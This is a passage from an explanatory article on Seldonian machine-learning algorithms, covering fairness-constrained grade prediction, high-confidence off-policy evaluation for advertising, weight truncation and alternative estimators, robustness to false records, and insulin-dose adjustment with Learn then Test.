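4. Subtract. The difference is at most 58.3 − 43.7 = 14.6 points and at least 51.7 − 50.3 = 1.4 points.
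5. Take the absolute value. Both ends are positive, so nothing changes. An interval from −2 to 10 would have become 0 to 10.
6. Subtract the tolerance of 15 points. The upper bound on g is −0.4 points, which is below zero, so the algorithm returns the classifier.

By the union bound, all four bounds hold together with probability at least 95%, and when they do, the bound on g also holds. Some formulas need fewer bounds. For example, a simple limit on the false positive rate needs only an upper bound, which can use all of δ.

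Combining intervals makes the test stricter than necessary. Step 4 allows for the men's rate being at the top of its interval while the women's is at the bottom, although two independent samples rarely have such large errors in opposite directions. If the test used t bounds throughout, the combined upper bound on the difference would be 13.0 points, compared with 11.1 from a t-test applied directly to the difference, as in QNDLR. But combining intervals lets the user write almost any formula without a statistician having to devise a new test for it.

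The choice of formula can decide whether a classifier passes. Disparate impact, another common definition, compares the same two positive rates but limits their ratio:

`min((PR | [M])/(PR | [F]), (PR | [F])/(PR | [M])) >= 0.8`

The observed ratio in the example is 47/55, or 0.85, which is above the limit. But the lower bound on the ratio is 43.7/58.3, or 0.75, so the algorithm would return NSF. The same classifier would need about 7,900 held-out students of each gender to pass.

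Users who would rather not write formulas can label outcomes instead, but labelling predictions is harder than labelling records of past events. In the grade problem, the user would have to judge both possible predictions for every student. A regression model can make infinitely many predictions, so the user must supply a function that labels them.

### Five definitions and two rival methods

Thomas and colleagues tested five definitions of fairness, one at a time, with δ = 0.05. They compared their algorithms with ordinary classifiers and with two methods designed for fairness. Fairlearn, published in 2018, trains a classifier under limits on differences between groups' rates. Fairness Constraints, published in 2017, limits the covariance between group membership and the model's output as a substitute for limiting disparate impact, which is hard to optimise directly. The table lists the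 limit for each definition and which of the two methods was designed or set up for it. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial E* gives the full formulas.

| Definition | Limit | Method intended for it |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Lower positive rate at least 0.80 of the higher | Fairness Constraints |
| Demographic parity | Positive rates differ by at most 0.15 | Fairlearn |
| Equal opportunity | False negative rates differ by at most 0.20 | Neither |
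| Predictive equality | False positive rates differ by at most 0.20 | Neither |
| Equalised odds | Sum of the two differences in error rates at most 0.35 | Fairlearn |

The limit of 0.80 comes from a hiring rule that a Californian advisory committee developed in 1971, although the machine-learning definition doesn't always match the legal one. The other limits are illustrative, and some are loose. For example, among students who would reach a GPA of 3.0, a classifier could miss 10% of the men and 30% of the women and still meet the limit for equal opportunity.

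At each training-set size, Thomas and colleagues ran 250 trials, each with a random training set and a larger evaluation set drawn from the remaining students. This procedure estimates the failure rate far better than leave-one-out, although large training sets drawn from the same 43,303 students still overlap. They tested a Seldonian classifier, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, and a quasi-Seldonian one, which uses the t-test.

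Both Seldonian classifiers kept their failure rates below 5% for every definition of fairness and every amount of data. The ordinary classifiers usually broke the fairness limits, however much data they had. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints each broke some limits, depending on the definition and the amount of data.

Many of these comparisons put the rival methods at a disadvantage. Fairness Constraints was built only for disparate impact, so its results on the other four definitions are weak evidence of its quality. The Fairlearn code could enforce demographic parity and equalised odds, so Thomas and colleagues set it to enforce equalised odds for the other three definitions. Equalised odds covers both error rates, which makes it a reasonable substitute for equal opportunity and predictive equality, but not for disparate impact. One of the tolerances they tried in these cases was 1.0, which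 imposes no limit because two rates can't differ by more than 1.

Fairness Constraints can therefore be properly compared with the Seldonian algorithms only on disparate impact, and Fairlearn only on demographic parity and equalised odds. Even on these definitions, both methods often returned unfair classifiers when they had little training data. With small samples, the Seldonian algorithms often returned NSF, and the classifiers they did return were sometimes less accurate. With enough data, they nearly always returned a classifier, and its accuracy was close to that of the best alternatives.

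The rival methods failed more often largely because they always return a model and have no safety test. Thomas and colleagues point out that Fairlearn could be used within a Seldonian algorithm, for example to choose the candidate for the safety test. The experiment is therefore good evidence for adding a safety test, but it doesn't show which method is best at finding fair classifiers.

The developers of the Seldonian Toolkit later repeated the experiment with a newer version of Fairlearn and a limit of 0.20 for demographic parity. They included the quasi-Seldonian classifier but neither the strict one nor Fairness Constraints. Fairlearn had improved greatly and came close to the best possible accuracy with almost any amount of data, but it still broke the limits, most often the one for disparate impact. The quasi-Seldonian classifier needed the most data and was the only one that always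 satisfied the constraints.

This rerun used only 50 trials per data size. Even if an algorithm never fails in 50 trials, its true failure rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, so the rerun alone can't confirm that the rate is below 5%. With 250 trials and no failures, the upper limit would be 1.2%. The rerun also used Fairlearn 0.7.0, which dates from July 2021. Version 0.14.0 came out in June 2026, according to piwheels' *fairlearn*, and neither experiment shows how well it would do.

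### When definitions conflict

Some definitions of fairness are incompatible when groups differ in how often they succeed. Suppose that 60% of women and 40% of men reach a GPA of 3.0. In both groups, a classifier approves 80% of the students who will reach that GPA and 30% of those who won't. It satisfies equalised odds, but 80% of the women it approves reach a 3.0, compared with only 64% of the men.

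A user might also want predictions to be equally reliable for both groups, which Thomas and colleagues list as "conditional use accuracy equality". When the two groups' success rates differ, a useful classifier can meet both requirements exactly only if it makes no mistakes. Entrance exams don't predict grades that well, so a Seldonian algorithm should return NSF with high probability if the tolerances are narrow.

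Not every conflict leads to NSF. A classifier that predicts success for everyone satisfies all five definitions in the table, because in both groups its positive rate and false positive rate are 100% and its false negative rate is zero. A user who demanded all five with narrow tolerances might therefore receive a model that is useless for admissions. The user can prevent this by adding a minimum accuracy constraint. The algorithm should then return NSF if no fair classifier is accurate enough.

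When the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" (NSF), the user can't tell whether the constraints conflict, there is too little data, or the search missed a good model. Thomas and colleagues and UMass list this as an open problem, and UMass suggests that the algorithm could estimate how much more data it would need.

Until then, users have to investigate the cause themselves. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial D* recommends first running the search for longer or with different settings. If the result is still NSF, there may be too little data or the constraints may be too strict, and repeated trials with different amounts of data can help users tell which. If the solution rate rises with the amount of data, that suggests more data would help. A rate that stays at zero suggests that the constraints are too strict, though it could also mean that far more data is needed.

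The safety test results can also suggest why a classifier failed. In the disparate impact example, the observed ratio was 0.85 and the lower bound was 0.75, so the classifier looked acceptable but the sample was too small to confirm it. If the observed ratio had been 0.75, more data would probably not have helped that classifier. Neither result can prove that the constraints conflict, because a better search might find a classifier that satisfies them all. Any new attempt needs fresh held-out data.

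### The Seldonian Toolkit

The Seldonian Toolkit lets other people apply these methods to their own data. Its developers released a first alpha version in September 2022, and Hoag and colleagues described it in a 2023 paper. It has three parts:

- The Engine is a Python library that selects a candidate and runs the safety test.
- The Experiments library repeats this many times with different amounts of data and plots accuracy, solution rate and failure rate.
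- A graphical interface lets users build constraints by dragging blocks into place, or start from one of five ready-made fairness definitions.

According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview*, constraints can combine numbers and rates using the four arithmetic operations, minimum, maximum, absolute value and the exponential function. Developers can also add their own measures. Constraints can apply to combinations of groups, for example by limiting the false positive rate for women of one ethnicity to 20%. But narrow groups have few members in the held-out data. With 100 relevant cases, Hoeffding's margin at δ = 0.05 is 12 points, so the observed rate would have to be below 8% to pass.

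According to Tutorial D, the Experiments library resamples the user's data with replacement and treats the original data as the ground truth, because it can't draw new data sets from the real world. This gives a reasonable estimate of how often the algorithm will return a model and how often that model will break the limit, but the real rates may differ.

The toolkit is still best regarded as research software. According to Tutorial E, it supports only quasi-Seldonian algorithms. The graphical interface helps users specify constraints, but the Seldonian ML home page still describes training models in it without programming as a future feature. The published versions of the Engine have numbers that begin with 0, which mark pre-releases under the project's rules in PyPI's *Core library for Seldonian algorithms*.

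The Seldonian Toolkit's *Changelog* lists features added over time, including support for neural networks built with PyTorch or TensorFlow, problems with more than two classes, decision trees and random forests, although the home page still says that random forests are unsupported. It also lists a bug, since fixed, that sometimes put the wrong sample size into the confidence intervals. If that size is too large, the margin is too narrow and unacceptable models can pass.

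### Harms that nobody names

A Seldonian algorithm limits only the harms that the user has specified, and it does not give machines a sense of morality. Thomas and colleagues say at the start of their 2019 paper that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour "that the user never considered". In their insulin experiment, the constraint covered low blood sugar, and the algorithm often increased the time that the simulated patient spent with high blood sugar.

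A classifier that predicts student grades under a constraint on gender can still be unfair to students from poor families or rural schools. Even for gender, QNDLR limits only the average error. If a model overrated half of the women by 0.5 grade points and underrated the other half by the same amount, the errors would cancel out and the model could satisfy the constraint.

A constraint can also encourage a new harm. Suppose a classifier overlooks 10% of the capable men and 35% of the capable women, and the user limits the difference to 20 percentage points. The algorithm could meet this limit by overlooking fewer capable women or more capable men, and it will use whichever option reduces overall accuracy less. To rule out the second option, the user has to add another constraint, such as a limit on the false negative rate for men.

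This objection applies to any method that relies on a written specification, including penalties and ordinary fairness constraints. The Seldonian framework can at least accommodate more harms as people identify them, because dividing δ among more constraints widens the margins only slowly. But each addition gives a candidate another way to fail the test, and no list can include a harm that nobody has foreseen. Some known harms are also hard to put into a formula. Hoag and colleagues mention a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger, a harm that anyone could recognise but few could define mathematically.

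Choosing a definition of fairness also requires human judgment. Demographic parity, equalised odds and equally reliable predictions all have a claim to be called fair, and the data can't determine which to use. Thomas and colleagues leave the choice to the people who know the application.

Those people must also decide whom the constraint should protect. The grade data cover only students who enrolled, because nobody knows what grades rejected applicants would have earned. If a university used the classifier to screen applicants, this guarantee would not hold, because applicants are a different population from enrolled students.

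## Choosing advertisements from the records of an older system

The Seldonian framework grew partly out of a problem in online advertising. A company has one system that chooses which advertisement to show each visitor, and a newer one that might earn more clicks. Trying the newer system on live visitors could lose money. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) showed how to test the newer system using the older one's records. The company sets a minimum number of clicks per visitor, and the probability that the test accepts a system that earns fewer is at most δ.

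Each system follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions from what it observes. The record of one visitor, called a trajectory, lists what the old policy knew at each step, which advertisement it showed, and whether the visitor clicked. The return is the total number of clicks in a trajectory, and a policy's performance ρ is its average return. The constraint function is then the shortfall:

g(θ) = ρ_min − ρ(θ)

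Here ρ_min is the minimum performance the company will accept, usually that of the old policy. A lower bound on ρ gives an upper bound on g, so the safety test accepts the new policy if the lower bound is at least ρ_min. Thomas and colleagues (2019) describe such methods as Seldonian or quasi-Seldonian algorithms that work with only one definition of undesirable behaviour, a fall in the main objective. The insulin experiment in the next section measures harm separately from the main objective.

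### Reweighting old records

The grade-prediction algorithms could compare any model's predictions with the grades in the records. An advertiser's records are less complete because they show only how visitors responded to the advertisements they saw. Importance sampling can still estimate how well a new policy for choosing advertisements would perform, by giving more weight to the records that the new policy would have produced more often than the older system did.

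Suppose there are two advertisements, A and B. The old policy shows A to 90% of visitors, and the new policy would show each to half of them. The table gives the expected result for 10,000 visitors under the old policy.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the old policy | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability under the new policy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight (new divided by old) | 0.56 | 5 |
| True click rate | 2% | 4% |
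| Clicks in the records | 180 | 40 |
| Weighted clicks | 100 | 200 |

The weighted clicks add up to 300, or 3% of 10,000. That percentage matches the new policy's true click rate, since half of 2% plus half of 4% is 3%. The old policy's rate is 2.2%.

The estimate is right on average because the old probabilities cancel:

Σ old(a) × [new(a) / old(a)] × click rate(a) = Σ new(a) × click rate(a)

The sums run over the advertisements a. To do this calculation, the company needs to know the probability with which the old policy chose each advertisement, but not the click rates.

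An estimate can be right on average and still be far off in nearly every sample. If the old policy had shown B to only one visitor in 1,000, the weight for B would be 500. Among 10,000 visitors, about ten would see B, and in two samples out of three none of them would click. The estimate would then be about 1%. A single click on B would raise it to 6%, although the true rate is still 3%.

If the old policy never showed B, the estimate would leave out B's clicks and be too low on average. A lower bound computed from it would still be valid, because returns can't be negative.

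When a policy makes several decisions about the same visitor, the weight of the trajectory is the product of the weights of the decisions:

weighted return = return × [new(a₁) / old(a₁)] × … × [new(a_T) / old(a_T)]

T is the number of decisions, also called the horizon, and each probability depends on what the policy knew at that step.

### Cutting off the largest values

Products of weights can be large enough to make the usual bounds useless. Thomas and colleagues showed this on the mountain car problem, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They used 100,000 trajectories of up to 20 steps and scaled the returns to lie between 0 and 1. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest in the data was about 316 and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of about −5.8 million, and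 the empirical Bernstein bound gave about −130,000. Performance can't be negative, so neither bound gives any information about the policy.

Their solution was to replace every weighted return above a threshold c with c itself. This can only lower the average, so any valid lower bound on the new average is also a valid lower bound on the original one. The remaining values lie between 0 and c, and the empirical Bernstein bound applies to them:

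L = ȳ − s √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Here ȳ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the n truncated values. This is the formula from the hiring problem, turned into a lower bound, with c in place of the full range b. For the mountain car it gave 0.154. Anderson's bound, which depends on the largest observed value and not on the largest possible one, gave 0.055.

Truncation works only for lower bounds. Cutting off large values of a harm would make the harm look smaller, so an upper bound computed from the truncated values could be too low. A user who wants to limit a harm can instead score each trajectory by how free of harm it was, and put a lower bound on that score.

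Choosing the threshold c involves a compromise, because a high value makes the last term of the formula large, while a low one discards much of the new policy's estimated performance. In the example where B was rare, a threshold of 50 would reduce the average estimate from 3% to 1.2%. The old policy earns about 2%, so the test would reject the new policy even though it is better. In the mountain car problem, the best threshold was about 100.

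The user must choose c without looking at the data used to compute the bound, for the same reason that the algorithm must not use held-out data to choose a candidate. Thomas and colleagues used one twentieth of the trajectories to choose c and the rest to compute the bound.

### The marketing experiment

Thomas and colleagues, all at Adobe Research, then tested the method on advertising. They used records from a Fortune 50 company's website to build a simulator in which they could measure any policy's true performance. The simulator describes each visitor with 31 numbers, and a policy chooses between two classes of advertisement 20 times per visitor.

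The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086, an improvement of 12%. With 2 million trajectories from the old policy, the 95% lower bound on the new policy's performance was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. Such a small guaranteed gain might not justify the cost of switching, but another 3 million trajectories raised the bound to 0.0803. The new policy then ran in the simulator and produced a million trajectories of its own. With these added, the paper gives the final bound as 0.81, which must be a misprint, probably for 0.081. Hoeffding's inequality never gave a lower bound above −22.

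Each of these bounds holds with 95% probability on its own. By the union bound, all three hold together with probability at least 85%.

The real website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so 2 million trajectories was a realistic amount of data, but a live trial would need far less. If clicks were independent of each other, the same kind of bound could show the improvement after the new policy had served about 10,000 visitors. An advertiser might reasonably prefer the live trial. The case for using old records is stronger in medicine, where a trial of a bad policy could injure people.

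### Searching for a better policy

Evaluation requires someone to propose a new policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) added an algorithm that searches for one. It selects a candidate policy using one fifth of the trajectories, tests it on the rest, and returns the candidate if it passes or NSF if it doesn't. Later Seldonian algorithms use the same structure.

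With few trajectories, candidate selection tends to pick policies that look good only by chance. To reduce this problem, the algorithm can restrict the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one:

mixed(a) = α × new(a) + (1 − α) × old(a)

Cross-validation on the candidate data sets α, a number between 0 and 1. If the old policy shows an advertisement with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixed policy shows it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. Mixing also keeps the weights small. An advertisement that the old policy shows 10% of the time can have a weight of up to 10 under an unrestricted policy, but at most 1.9 when α is 0.1.

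Thomas and colleagues compared three lower bounds in the safety test: the truncated bound, which is strict, Student's t-test, and the bootstrap. The bootstrap draws 2,000 new samples from the weighted returns, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages to estimate how uncertain the original average is. The researchers used a version called BCa, which also corrects for skew. An algorithm that uses the t-test or the bootstrap is quasi-Seldonian, or "semi-safe" in the paper's terms.

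They first checked the bounds on invented data with a long upper tail, like that of weighted returns. The strict bound made no errors in 100,000 trials at any sample size from 20 to 2,000. The bootstrap's error rate was about 5%, as intended. The t-test's error rate was lower with small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew.

The skew makes the t-test too cautious here, whereas it was too lenient for rare harms in the clinic example. A sample that happens to contain several very large values has a high average, which could push the lower bound above the true average. But those values also increase the measured spread, which pulls the bound back down. This is only a tendency, and Thomas and colleagues warn that both approximate methods can exceed the allowed error rate on some distributions.

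In the mountain car problem, the strict bound never allowed a policy change with 50 trajectories, but it did with 900, or with 400 when the search used mixtures. The t-test needed less data, and the bootstrap needed the least. With 5,000 trajectories, all three methods led to an optimal policy.

The marketing experiment in this paper used data from a different company. Again, the bootstrap found improvements with the least data, followed by the t-test and then the strict bound. The experiment covered about 3,000 trajectories, which was enough even for the strict bound. This is far fewer than the 2 million in the evaluation paper, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because the companies differed and this algorithm could choose a policy that was easy to verify, whereas the evaluation paper tested one that another algorithm had proposed.

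No method wrongly accepted a policy in the marketing experiment, but with only ten runs, this is weak evidence about the error rate. In the mountain car problem, which had 100 runs, every method's error rate was below 0.6%.

### Repeating the improvement

An advertiser keeps collecting data, so it can repeat the process. Thomas and colleagues call the repeated version Daedalus, after the mythical inventor who urged his son Icarus to be careful. Each round works as follows:

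1. Use the accepted policy with the best estimated performance to collect a new batch of trajectories.
2. Add one fifth of the batch to the candidate data and the rest to the held-out data.
3. Select a candidate and test it against ρ_min.
4. If the candidate passes and its estimated performance beats that of every accepted policy, accept it and discard the held-out data.

Running the algorithm repeatedly helps because each better policy produces records that are more informative about even better policies. With 200 trajectories in the mountain car problem, the average return was about 0.6 when the algorithm ran once with one of the approximate bounds, and between 0.7 and 0.86 when it ran repeatedly.

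The guarantee covers each round separately. The paper states that the probability of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds is at most 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects this bound to kδ, which reaches 50% after ten rounds at δ = 0.05. The threshold ρ_min also stays at the original policy's performance unless the user raises it, so a later policy can perform worse than the one it replaces without falling below ρ_min.

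The experiments used a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps the old held-out data after accepting a policy. This gives the test more data each round, but the old data has already influenced which policy collects new records, and so which candidate comes next. Even with the strict bound, the guarantee holds only until the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues expected the resulting error to be small compared with the safety margin in the strict bound, and the low error rates in their experiments are consistent with that.

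All versions assume that future visitors will behave like past ones. Thomas and colleagues point out that this isn't quite true, so advertisers commonly retrain their policies every day.

### Why long sequences defeat the weights

Suppose the old policy chooses between two advertisements at random, and the new policy shows whichever one it favours with probability 0.9. Each decision multiplies the weight by 1.8 if the old policy happened to choose the favoured advertisement and by 0.2 if it didn't. These average 1, so the weight of a whole trajectory also averages 1. But the average hides what happens to individual trajectories:

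| Decisions | Median weight | Largest possible weight | Old trajectories worth one new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006 | 357 | 141 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 127,000 | 20,000 |
| 50 | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 6 × 10¹² | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 7 × 10⁻²³ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²¹ |

The last column uses the average squared weight, a common rule of thumb, to estimate how many old trajectories carry as much information as one collected under the new policy. At 20 decisions per trajectory, a million old trajectories carry about as much information as 50 new ones, and at 100 decisions no company could collect enough old trajectories.

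With long horizons, nearly every trajectory has a weight close to zero, and the average depends on a few trajectories with enormous weights, which probably don't appear in the data. If one does appear, truncation removes most of its weight. The lower bound remains valid but falls to about zero. The weights avoid these extremes only if the new policy differs very little from the old one, which also limits how much it can improve on the old one.

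Tang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration*, tested the truncated bound on a simulated pendulum with a horizon of 100. They divided each lower bound by the true performance, so a perfect bound would give a ratio of 1. With 30 trajectories, the ratio was −0.0003 for the truncated bound and 0.85 for their own bound.

The data contributed almost nothing to the truncated bound. Tang and colleagues tried several thresholds and reported the best result. For every sample size, that result equals the last term of the formula at the smallest threshold, 0.001, so the truncated returns must have averaged almost exactly zero. However, 30 trajectories would be too few for this bound even with a short horizon, because the last term alone would subtract about 0.3 at a threshold of 1, the lowest that the 2015 method allows. The experiment shows that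 the bound is useless with a long horizon and little data, but it doesn't separate the two causes.

### Replacing or supplementing the weights

Tang and colleagues use a value function instead of weights. This function gives the expected future reward after taking a particular action in a particular state. Each recorded step rules out some value functions, and the method finds the highest and lowest performance among those that remain. This works only if the user limits how sharply the value function can change between similar situations, because otherwise its value between the recorded points could be anything. The user can learn from the records that this limit is too strict, but not that it is loose enough. The method also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which is reasonable for a pendulum but not for people looking at advertisements.

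*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (Feng, Ren and colleagues, 2020) uses value functions to compute intervals that allow for chance. In control problems with horizons of 50 and 100, the method produced useful intervals from as few as 20 trajectories, without needing the old policy's action probabilities. Its guarantee requires the true value function to belong to a family that the user chooses. A smaller family gives narrower intervals but is more likely to exclude the true function.

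Another approach is to build a model of the environment from the records and run the new policy in it. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, combined such models with the bootstrap. In a version of the mountain car problem with a horizon of 100, their method gave tighter bounds than bootstrapping weighted returns. However, a model of the wrong type stays wrong however much data the user collects. When they deliberately used an unsuitable type of model in a second problem, the bound settled at a value that was too low. They warn that in other problems the bound could be too high and make a bad policy look safe.

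Doubly robust estimators use a model but correct its errors with weights. For a single decision, the estimate from each record is:

model's prediction for the new policy + weight × (actual outcome − model's prediction for the action taken)

In the first advertising example, suppose a model correctly predicts a click rate of 2% for A but predicts 3% for B, whose true rate is 4%. It therefore predicts 2.5% for the new policy. B appears in 10% of the records with a weight of 5, and the model's prediction for B is 1 point too low, so the correction averages 0.1 × 5 × 1 = 0.5 points. This raises the estimate to the true rate of 3%. Thomas and Brunskill extended this type of estimator in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* and reported mean squared errors often orders of magnitude lower than those of earlier methods.

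The improvement depends on how predictable the outcomes are. A good model of a car on a hill can predict nearly everything that happens, which leaves little for the weights to correct. But even a perfect model of click rates can't predict which visitor will click. In the example where B was rare, one click would still move the estimate by 4.8 percentage points, down from 5.

These estimators also don't automatically come with strict bounds. Hanna and colleagues used a weighted doubly robust version, which divides each weight by the sum of all the weights. This makes the estimate more stable but slightly biased. It also makes the individual terms depend on each other, while Hoeffding's inequality requires them to be independent. The researchers' bootstrap bounds are therefore approximate, and they still recommend strict bounds on weighted returns when safety must be guaranteed and there is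 enough data.

Wan, Li and Wu (2026) improve the strict bounds for single decisions in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*. Their bounds remain informative even when the weights have no upper limit, and they cover both averages and measures of risk, such as the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. The bounds also hold for all the candidate policies at once, so an algorithm can search for the best bound without holding out data for a separate test. However, the margin is wider for larger sets of policies. The method handles only one decision per person, so it doesn't solve the long-horizon problem.

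### False records

All these guarantees assume that the records are accurate. *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) showed that a few false records, sometimes just one, can cause a safety test to accept a policy worse than the old one. The main reason is that a large weight can make one record count as much as thousands of others. False records can come from faulty sensors and misread notes as well as from an attacker.

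Their remedy, an algorithm called Panacea, caps the weights. The user states the largest number of false records the data might contain and how much these can be allowed to raise the lower bound. Panacea then calculates a cap that keeps their combined effect within that limit. The protection fails if there are more false records than the user allowed for, and Ozisik and Thomas acknowledge that the number can be hard to estimate. A lower cap protects against more false records, but it also shrinks the contribution of genuine ones, so the algorithm keeps the old policy more often.

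## Adjusting insulin doses for one patient

Thomas and colleagues also built an algorithm that limits a harm separate from its objective, and tested it on insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes.

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood. Many inject a dose before each meal. Too small a dose leaves their blood sugar high, which damages their health over the years. Too large a dose causes hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma and death. Thomas and colleagues used a simple formula for the dose:

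dose = (current blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR

The target blood sugar is 108 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). CF, the correction factor, is how far one unit of insulin lowers blood sugar, and CR is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit covers. For someone with a reading of 138 who is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, the formula gives 8 units if CF is 15 and CR is 10, and 9.1 units if CR is 8.5 instead.

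The right values differ from patient to patient. Diabetologists usually set and adjust them at visits every three to six months, according to *Importance Sampling with Unequal Support* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016). The algorithm adjusts them using the patient's own daily records.

### A constraint relative to the starting policy

The objective penalises every minute of the day by the squared distance of blood sugar from the target. The penalty is twice as large below the target as above it, so a reading of 70 costs as much as one of 162. The constraint counts only the penalties below the target:

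g(θ) = average low-sugar penalty under θ − average low-sugar penalty under the starting policy

A new policy is therefore acceptable only if it does not make low blood sugar more common or more severe, on average, than it already is. The double penalty in the objective doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a new policy cuts the average penalty for high blood sugar from 0.07 to 0.03 but raises the penalty for low blood sugar from 0.03 to 0.05. The objective improves, but the policy violates the constraint.

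Because the constraint is relative to the starting policy, that policy has a g of exactly zero, and keeping it after an answer of NSF never violates the constraint. With an absolute limit, such as at most 1% of the day below 70 mg/dL, the starting policy might exceed the limit, and NSF would then leave in place a policy that the user considers unacceptable. However, a relative constraint sets a low standard when the starting policy is bad.

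The user only has to recognise a bad day, score it −1 and score every other day 0, without knowing which doses cause trouble. The constraint then requires that bad days become no more frequent. Yes-or-no scores are easy to assign but carry little information. If bad days make up 10% of days under the starting policy and 2% under a better one, the algorithm described below would typically need roughly 450 days of records for the better policy to pass.

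The guarantee also applies to an individual patient. A clinical trial usually shows that a treatment is better on average across a population, but the treatment may still be worse for some patients.

### Testing every candidate

A pair of values for CR and CF is a policy. The algorithm chooses a distribution over policies, in this case a range from which the system draws a new pair at random each day. Without this variation, the records could not show how other pairs would perform. The starting range runs from 8.5 to 11 for CR and from 10 to 15 for CF. Thomas and colleagues gave the algorithm 27 candidates, each a range covering a quarter of the starting one.

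The algorithm estimates how a candidate would perform by reweighting the records with importance sampling. A day whose pair lies inside the candidate's range gets a weight of 4, and any other day gets 0. Each day has one random draw and therefore one weight, however many meals the patient eats, so the algorithm avoids the long products of weights that make importance sampling useless for long sequences of advertisements.

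Even these simple weights add noise. Suppose 13 of 40 recorded days fall inside a candidate's range, when 10 would be expected, and each of the 13 scores −0.10. Ordinary importance sampling gives 4 × 13 × (−0.10) / 40 = −0.13 instead of −0.10. Thomas and Brunskill's version discards the days outside the range and corrects for the known probability of falling inside it. Here that amounts to averaging the 13 days, which gives −0.10. In their tests on the same simulated patient, this version gave much tighter confidence intervals than ordinary importance sampling.

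The insulin algorithm then works as follows, with δ = 0.05:

1. Compute an upper bound on the starting policy's average safety score, where a higher score means less low blood sugar.
2. Compute a lower bound on the same score for each of the 27 candidates.
3. Keep the candidates whose lower bound is at least as high as the bound from step 1.
4. Return the remaining candidate with the best estimated objective, or NSF if none remains.

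The algorithm computes 28 bounds and allows each a failure probability of δ/28. By the union bound, all 28 hold at once with probability at least 95%, so with at least that probability every candidate that passes step 3 is acceptable. Step 4 can therefore reuse the same records, and the algorithm needs no held-out data. The algorithm is quasi-Seldonian because the bounds come from the t-test.

Whether this is better than testing a single candidate depends largely on the number of candidates. Dividing δ among more tests widens each margin, and the table shows how much more data is needed to make the margin as narrow as it is with one candidate. The numbers are calculated assuming large samples and include the bound for the starting policy.

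| Candidates tested | Margin in standard errors | Data needed, relative to one candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.61 | 1.8 |
| 27 | 2.91 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 3.29 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.89 | 3.9 |

Holding out 60% of the data for a single test requires a similar increase in data, since the whole data set must be 1.7 times as large as the part used for the test. Judged by the margin alone, testing every candidate is better when there are up to about eight, or up to about 17 if the alternative holds out half of the data.

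But a split also requires the algorithm to pick the right candidate from the data not reserved for the test. With 75 days of records, using 40% for candidate selection would leave seven or eight relevant days per candidate, and if the algorithm picked poorly, better candidates would go untested. Testing all 27 gives every good candidate a chance to pass. Thomas and colleagues don't settle when each design is better. They recommend theirs for users who have a few ideas about how to improve a policy and fix those ideas before looking at the data. With infinitely many possible models, as in regression, δ can't be divided this way.

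### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turned the testing of many candidates into a general method. It starts with a model that someone has already trained and that has an adjustable setting, such as the threshold above which a classifier reports a tumour. The user chooses a measure of risk, a limit α and an allowed failure probability δ. The method then does the following:

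1. List the settings to consider.
2. For each setting, use fresh data to compute a p-value for the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α. This is, in effect, the smallest δ at which the setting would pass a test on its own.
3. Apply a rule that keeps the probability of passing even one unacceptable setting at or below δ.
4. Choose any setting that passed, using the same data if convenient, or abstain if none did.

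This guarantee is a Seldonian constraint with g equal to the risk minus α. For step 3, the insulin algorithm uses the simplest rule, the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ equally among the tests. This rule does not account for the tendency of neighbouring settings to pass or fail together.

Fixed-sequence testing uses this fact. The user orders the settings before seeing the data, starting with those most likely to be safe. The method tests each one at the full δ and stops at the first failure. It can pass an unacceptable setting only if it passes the first unacceptable one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. A more general rule gives each setting a share of δ and, when a setting passes, moves its share to neighbouring settings.

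Insulin dosing would suit a fixed sequence well. A doctor knows in advance that a higher CR means less insulin, so the algorithm could test the candidates in order from highest CR to lowest. The margin would then be the same as for a single candidate, and the tests would need less than half as much data as with 27 equal shares. However, one unlucky failure early in the sequence would end the search.

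These rules make very large searches possible. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues adjusted two thresholds in an image classifier that flags unfamiliar images and gives a set of possible labels for the rest. They wanted it to flag at most 5% of familiar images and to omit the correct label from at most 1% of its sets. There were about a million combinations of thresholds to choose from. With 8,000 images for testing and δ = 0.1, the procedure broke a limit in 10% of trials, the highest rate δ allowed.

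Learn then Test still splits the data, because the tests must use records that the model wasn't trained on. It also works only when a few settings control the model's behaviour. Within these limits, it can regulate a model that a third party has trained, and it meets the Seldonian definition. Prinster and colleagues write that a Seldonian algorithm can't regulate such a model, which is true of the regression and insulin algorithms but not of Learn then Test.

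### Results for one simulated patient

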